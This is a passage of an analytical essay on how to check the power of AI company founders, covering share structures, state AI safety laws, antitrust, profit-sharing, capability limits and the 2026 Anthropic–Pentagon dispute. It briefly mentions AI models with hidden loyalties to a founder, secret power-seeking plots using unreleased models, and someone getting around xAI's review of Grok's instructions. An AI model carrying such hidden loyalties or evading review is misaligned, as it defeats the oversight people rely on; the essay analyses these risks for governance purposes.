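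On 18 May 2026 a federal jury found that Elon Musk had waited too long to bring his claims, so the verdict didn't settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The case did force OpenAI to disclose documents, which the critics used in their account of Altman's outside investments. But few donors could afford such a lawsuit, and lawsuits by wealthy rivals are a poor substitute for regulation.

### Do simpler tools work better?

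A time limit on extra votes has probably helped to remove at least one founder. The software company Twilio listed in 2016 with extra votes that expired after seven years, in June 2023. Activist investors pushed for changes, and Jeff Lawson, the company's co-founder and chief executive, stepped down in January 2024. The investors were unhappy with Twilio's financial performance, so the case shows that a time limit can make a founder answer to shareholders, but it does not show that a limit protects the public.

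Bebchuk and Kastiel propose a limit of ten or fifteen years. If Meta had adopted the ten-year limit when it listed in 2012, Zuckerberg would already have lost his majority, but the other shareholders can't impose one without his votes. Anthropic's Class F share expires when too few founders remain, rather than on a fixed date. KSL reports that the board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would make it slower to replace. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company at that point, but he thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety.

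Independent directors have removed founders who lacked a majority of the votes. Apple's board sided against Steve Jobs in 1985 and removed him as head of the Macintosh division, and he soon left the company. When a founder controls the votes, the company's need for money has sometimes been a more effective check. Adam Neumann had majority control of the office company WeWork in 2019, when it was running out of cash. After investors rejected its planned listing, he gave up both his control and his job as chief executive. Anthropic is in a much stronger financial position. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand before its listing, but he also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so it may still need investors' goodwill.

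Whistleblowers helped stop Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos. She controlled more than 99% of the votes, and the company's board of eminent former officials failed to restrain her. In 2015 Erika Cheung, a former Theranos laboratory worker, wrote to federal regulators about unreliable tests. Inspectors found serious problems, and in 2016 regulators barred Holmes from owning or running a laboratory for two years.

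Cheung succeeded because a regulator already had the power to inspect and close laboratories. AI staff also need to be free to speak. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. It dropped these terms after the news site Vox reported them.

A rule that no single person may command a company's most capable AI would guard more directly against the secret plots that Davidson and colleagues describe. Two people might have to approve each sensitive use, with a record that neither could alter. No such rule is known to have stopped a founder, though a plot that failed early might never become public. In May 2025, somebody got around xAI's existing review process for changes to Grok's instructions.

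American nuclear forces have a similar rule, under which a single officer can't launch a missile. But it doesn't restrain the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's approval. An AI company's rule would have the same gap if the founder could dismiss the second person for refusing. When Musk reportedly ordered Ukraine's internet cut, requiring a second signature from another SpaceX employee would probably have changed little. For the rule to restrain a founder, the second person would have to answer to somebody the founder doesn't control.

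## What can governments do, and does moving control to them help?

A government is the obvious source of a check that a founder doesn't control. It can make companies publish more, change how many of them compete, redistribute their profits or limit what anyone may build, but only some of these measures reduce a founder's power.

| Measure | Effect on a founder's power |
|---|---|
| Disclosure and audit laws | Make its use more visible |
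| Break-ups and access rules | Reduce it by giving people alternatives, unless the same founder controls those too |
| Public computing | Hardly reduces it at today's scale |
| Windfall commitments | Move money but leave the votes alone |
| Public stakes | Reduce it only if the shares carry votes that the government uses |
| Wealth taxes | Reduce it slowly if the founder has to sell voting shares |
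| Collective bargaining over data | Reduces it if the people who produce the data can refuse |
| Capability limits | Restrict what a founder can build, but not who runs the company |
| International declarations | None so far |

### What do the state laws require?

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for companies that train the most powerful AI models. Large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and they must report serious incidents to the state.

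| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits start in 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |

Earlier drafts of New York's law included audits and whistleblower protections, but the final version omits both, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Part of the Illinois law takes effect later, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

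Illinois also requires regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its own models (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). This duty may matter most for founders, because the secret plots that Davidson and colleagues describe could rely on unreleased models.

All three laws leave the important decisions with the company. It writes its own framework, and in California it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The Illinois auditors will mostly check whether a company keeps promises it chose to make. The company will also hire the auditor, who then has a reason not to be too critical. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, and approved Enron's accounts until shortly before Enron collapsed.

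The penalties are small too. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine it up to the same amount for a first violation. Anthropic spent about $1 million on computing every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

Disclosure can still change what a founder does, but only if staff, customers or prosecutors act on what they learn. For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues surveyed 29 European specialists in 2024. Concentration of power was their most common worry about democracy, and they broadly agreed that enforcing AI laws would matter more than the laws' technical details or scope. The group was small and included hardly anyone from industry.

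*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes state AI laws as an emerging patchwork, a common complaint from companies. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine think the three states' laws are similar enough to form a national standard in practice. Their view seems closer to the truth, since a company that meets the strictest version of each rule will mostly satisfy all three states. President Trump's executive order against state AI laws doesn't cancel them, as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* points out, but an act of Congress could.

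### Can competition policy weaken a founder?

Competition policy gives customers, workers and suppliers alternatives. The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants to end the largest technology firms' dominance of AI, counted the American cases against Google and Meta among the major legal wins for its side in 2025, but later rulings were less encouraging.

A federal judge found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he barred exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, but he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI companies had begun to compete with Google. Both sides appealed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta in 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 another judge ruled that Meta had no monopoly, because TikTok and YouTube now competed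 for the same users, and the FTC appealed. The FTC had allowed Meta to buy Instagram 13 years before the ruling.

A victory for the FTC might not have ended Zuckerberg's control of either Meta or Instagram. When a company splits off a subsidiary, its shareholders usually receive stakes in both parts, as Rockefeller did in 1911. If Instagram had kept Meta's share classes, Zuckerberg would have controlled both companies. To prevent that, a court would have had to order Instagram's sale to another buyer or forbid shares with extra votes.

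Access rules require a company to deal with its rivals on fair terms without breaking it up. The European Union's Digital Markets Act does this for the largest platforms. These rules can work faster than a break-up. For example, Meta announced in October 2025 that it would bar rival AI chatbots from WhatsApp, and in December Italy's competition authority ordered it to suspend the ban. But officials have to keep checking whether the terms are fair, usually with less information than the company has. A rule that opened the most capable AI models to every competitor could also spread dangerous capabilities.

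Governments can also pay for computing power that universities and small companies can use. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 advanced chips. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public cluster called CalCompute, but left the funding to later budgets. In 2023 a US task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a national research resource, which is less than Anthropic spent on computing in four weeks this autumn.

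Public computing on this scale lets independent researchers study AI models, but it won't produce a serious competitor to the leading companies. Spending enough to compete would mean taking tens of billions of dollars from other public services, and much of that money would go to the same chipmakers and cloud companies.

### Who should get the profits?

A windfall commitment is a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed the idea in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). In one illustration, a company gives away nothing on profits below 0.1% of the world's annual output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of output, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If world output were $120 trillion, a company with $2 trillion in annual profits would give away about $171 billion, or 8.5%.

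The promise costs almost nothing today, which makes it easier for a company to accept. But a company that rich might be able to escape its promise. OpenAI adopted a rule with a similar purpose in 2019, capping its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and assigning anything above that to its non-profit. It removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring, long before any investor had reached it.

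Public stakes are harder to cancel, because the government owns the shares. Altman proposed in 2021 that large American companies should hand over shares worth 2.5% of their value each year to a fund for all citizens. This would spread the gains, but its effect on control would depend on the type of share. For example, Anthropic could issue ordinary shares to the fund every year without reducing the 50.1% of the votes that its founders' Class F share carries.

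In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. A government that voted independently would gain some control over the company, but it would also have a financial reason to favour the company over its competitors and regulate it gently.

A wealth tax can weaken a founder's control if she sells shares to pay it. The founder in the earlier example of dual-class shares owns 10% of a company and has 52.6% of the votes. Suppose she sells shares each year to pay a 2% wealth tax, and the shares lose their extra votes when sold. After n years she owns 10 × 0.98ⁿ per cent of the company. She needs about 9.1% to outvote everyone else, so she loses her majority in the fifth year.

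A founder with other assets could pay the tax without selling shares, and one with Musk's share of SpaceX's votes would keep control for much longer. The tax would also do little to limit political spending by the very richest founders. The $474 million Musk spent on the 2026 midterms is less than 0.5% of a $100 billion fortune.

Recent attempts to pass such taxes have failed. In February 2025 France's National Assembly approved a minimum tax of 2% on fortunes above €100 million, but the Senate rejected it in June, and the Assembly voted it down in October by 228 to 172. A month later 78% of Swiss voters rejected a 50% tax on inheritances above 50 million francs. Opponents in both countries warned that rich people would leave. The French tax also posed a problem for start-up founders, who can be very rich on paper before their companies make a profit. Arthur Mensch, who co-founded the French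 AI company Mistral, said he couldn't afford it.

### Could people bargain over their data?

AI companies need writing, research and records that other people produce. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* proposes that these people negotiate as groups. It starts from the problem that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and most of the value goes to whoever can collect and process it on a large scale. A journalist who alone refuses to sell to an AI company loses the fee and barely affects the company, but a coalition of most journalists could demand payment, reports on how the company uses their work, or limits on what it builds with it.

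Sellers who join together to set terms can look like a cartel under competition law, so the paper calls for governments to create "safe harbour" rules to protect these coalitions. It argues that bargaining is preferable to ordinary regulation, partly because AI companies have enough political influence to weaken regulators. It also argues that open-weight models would probably not be enough, since the best closed models may stay ahead and any large model costs money to use.

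This is one of the few proposals that would give people outside a company a say in what it does, but it works only if they can withhold something the company needs. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could legally train its models on books it had bought, but could not build a library from pirated copies. Anthropic then paid $1.5 billion to settle the claims about the pirated books. If other courts agree that training on bought books is legal, a company can often buy a single copy instead of negotiating. A company can also refuse to deal, as Meta did after Canada passed a law in 2023 to make large platforms pay news publishers. Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there.

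### Can anyone limit the pace?

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress hasn't passed it. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover far more than superintelligence. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

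The leaders of OpenAI have suggested something more flexible. On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that nobody pass a limit without first showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web describes the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model gave the words that actually came next in a text of N words the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its perplexity is

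exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives each correct word a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a 50% chance has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would bar companies from going below a set level without permission.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. A model can become much better at writing software this way without getting better at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan objects to the measure more than to the idea of a limit, and basing the limit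 on a set of tests on dangerous tasks might avoid some of his objections.

For the question of founders' power, it matters more who sets the limit and who decides when to raise it. If the leading companies make these decisions themselves, the people who already control them also gain a say over their rivals' progress. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products might also break competition law unless a government approved it. A limit binds only those who accept it, so an agreement between American companies alone could give Chinese developers time to catch up.

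International efforts so far don't solve this problem. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

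Two weeks later Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue it. A global treaty may not be necessary at first, because a limit that the United States and China could verify would cover most of the world's AI computing power, but neither government has offered such a limit.

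### What did the Pentagon demand of Anthropic?

Most of these measures assume that power is safer with a government than with a founder. The best available test of that assumption is a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic allowed them to use it for work such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but its terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans when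 they wrote existing law.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to agree. He threatened either to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or to use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company that did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

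Taken literally, that order would have threatened Anthropic's survival, because Amazon and Google, which supply most of its computing power, both work for the military.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, and that the law the department cited there gave it no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. The evidence showed that Anthropic couldn't alter a model, shut it down or see what the department asked it once the department had installed it, although the department had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. The day after Hegseth formally made the designation, one of his senior officials emailed Amodei about the contract to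 say "we are very close here".

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The department would need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic could train each one to refuse certain work. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered sabotage and deception, not a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that the next supplier would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

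The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Lin's ruling was still in effect after the appeal decision (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the executive.

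### Who should have decided?

Hegseth complained that unelected technology executives wanted a veto over the armed forces. Critics of Musk make a similar complaint about his reported order to cut off Starlink near Kherson. Anyone who objects to Musk deciding where the Ukrainian army had internet, but accepts Amodei deciding what the American army does with AI, needs to explain the difference.

There is a partial reason to judge the two cases differently. Anthropic stated its limits in advance, in a contract that the department's suppliers had accepted, and offered to help the department move to another company, whereas Musk reportedly withdrew a service in the middle of an operation. Customers can plan around a limit they know about. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, gives the Pentagon's side, arguing that Lin paid too little attention to the uncertainty that arises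 when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty would be a good reason to choose another supplier, and Anthropic never disputed the department's right to do so. But it does not justify trying to stop other companies from trading with Anthropic.

Allowing "all lawful uses" also protects people only as well as the law does. American agencies can often buy location records from data brokers without a warrant. AI could combine these records into detailed accounts of millions of people's lives, and much of that might be legal. An elected legislature is the right body to close this gap in the law, but until it does, a company's refusal to allow such surveillance may be the only limit on it.

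A founder's refusal is a weak limit because it can keep one company's model out of a programme but can't stop the programme. Hegseth told Amodei he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

Governments have some advantages over founders. Voters can remove a president, and Lin's ruling shows that a court can overrule one. But her final judgment took six months, and the other case remained unsettled nine months after it began. A government can also do things that no company can, such as imprisoning people or sending troops. In the estimate discussed earlier, about two-thirds of the risk of extreme power concentration comes from routes that involve a head of government. Moving control of advanced AI from founders to a president would therefore remove the smaller danger but might increase the risk from heads of government.

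### One project or several developers?

Some people would develop the most advanced AI in a single public project. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A single project would have no domestic rivals to race, could guard its AI models more closely, and would answer to elected officials instead of shareholders. The racing model described earlier supports the first point.

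The Manhattan Project is a worrying model for accountability, though. In 1943 the secretary of war persuaded Harry Truman, who led a Senate committee investigating wartime spending, not to look into the project. Truman was later vice-president for nearly three months without learning what it was for, and he received a full briefing only in April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president.

Several developers can watch each other, and each can offer the public a defence against the others' AI. Suppose each developer has an independent 10% chance of falling under the control of someone who would misuse its AI to seize power. The risk is 10% with a single project, while with three developers there is a 27% chance that at least one falls under such control but only a 0.1% chance that all three do. Three developers are therefore much safer than one if the others can stop the misuse, which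 is more likely when it is a slow attempt to gain political control. They are much more dangerous if one developer can do irreversible harm before the others react, for example with weapons that are easier to use than to defend against.

The calculation also depends on how independent the companies are. Three companies that answer to the same president, use the same chips and hire from the same few universities could all fail together. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson tentatively oppose a merger, mainly because of the power it would give to whoever ran the project. They also doubt that it would slow the race much, because an American national project might prompt China to speed up.

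An international project could avoid putting one president in charge. The closest precedent is Intelsat, which a group of countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The American member, Comsat, began with 61% of the votes, but under the permanent agreement, from 1973, no member could cast more than 40%. The United States gave up its majority partly because it wanted other countries to use the system instead of building their own. But Intelsat's members were sharing a telephone service. Governments might be much less willing to share a technology that could decide wars. In 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control of atomic energy.

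Allowing several developers under a common limit on capability looks more promising than either a single project or an open race. If no company may pass the limit without showing that its safeguards work, companies have less reason to cut corners when a new rival appears. The limit would need outside testing and enforcement, which the Altman and Brockman proposal still lacks.

### Rules that bind both sides

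Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If one company's models had a hidden loyalty to its founder, the government could compare them with another company's and switch. Having several suppliers would also make it harder for one person to disrupt a service, as Musk could in Ukraine.

Buying from several suppliers makes the state less dependent on founders, but as the Anthropic dispute shows, it also lets a government replace any company that objects to what it is doing. That removes one of the few private checks on the state. The proposal therefore needs a companion law that sets the same limits on official use whichever company's model an agency buys. Then a president couldn't escape a limit on surveillance by changing suppliers, and founders wouldn't have to decide where to set it.

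A second proposal is to give several institutions access to the best AI, so that the executive doesn't have sole access. Legislators and judges who investigate a department may need AI as good as the department's to read its records and check its claims. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys services for the federal government, announced a deal to offer Claude to all three branches. But the GSA is part of the executive branch, and on 27 February it suspended all Anthropic models on its shared AI platform because the president told agencies to stop using them. Congress and the courts would have more secure access with their own contracts and budgets. Wider access makes leaks more likely, so their versions might have to exclude help with weapons or cyberattacks.

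The last proposal is to set rules on what officials may use AI for. A law could require military AI to refuse clearly illegal orders, including orders from the president, and to keep records that officials can't alter. Someone inside the government would have to inspect those records, because a company can't enforce such rules from outside. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon put two restrictions on the use of Claude, but Anthropic couldn't see whether the Pentagon followed them.

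Inspectors general do this kind of work in American departments, but Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. A judge later found that the dismissals were illegal but declined to reinstate the inspectors. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, is better protected because its head serves a 15-year term and only Congress can remove them.
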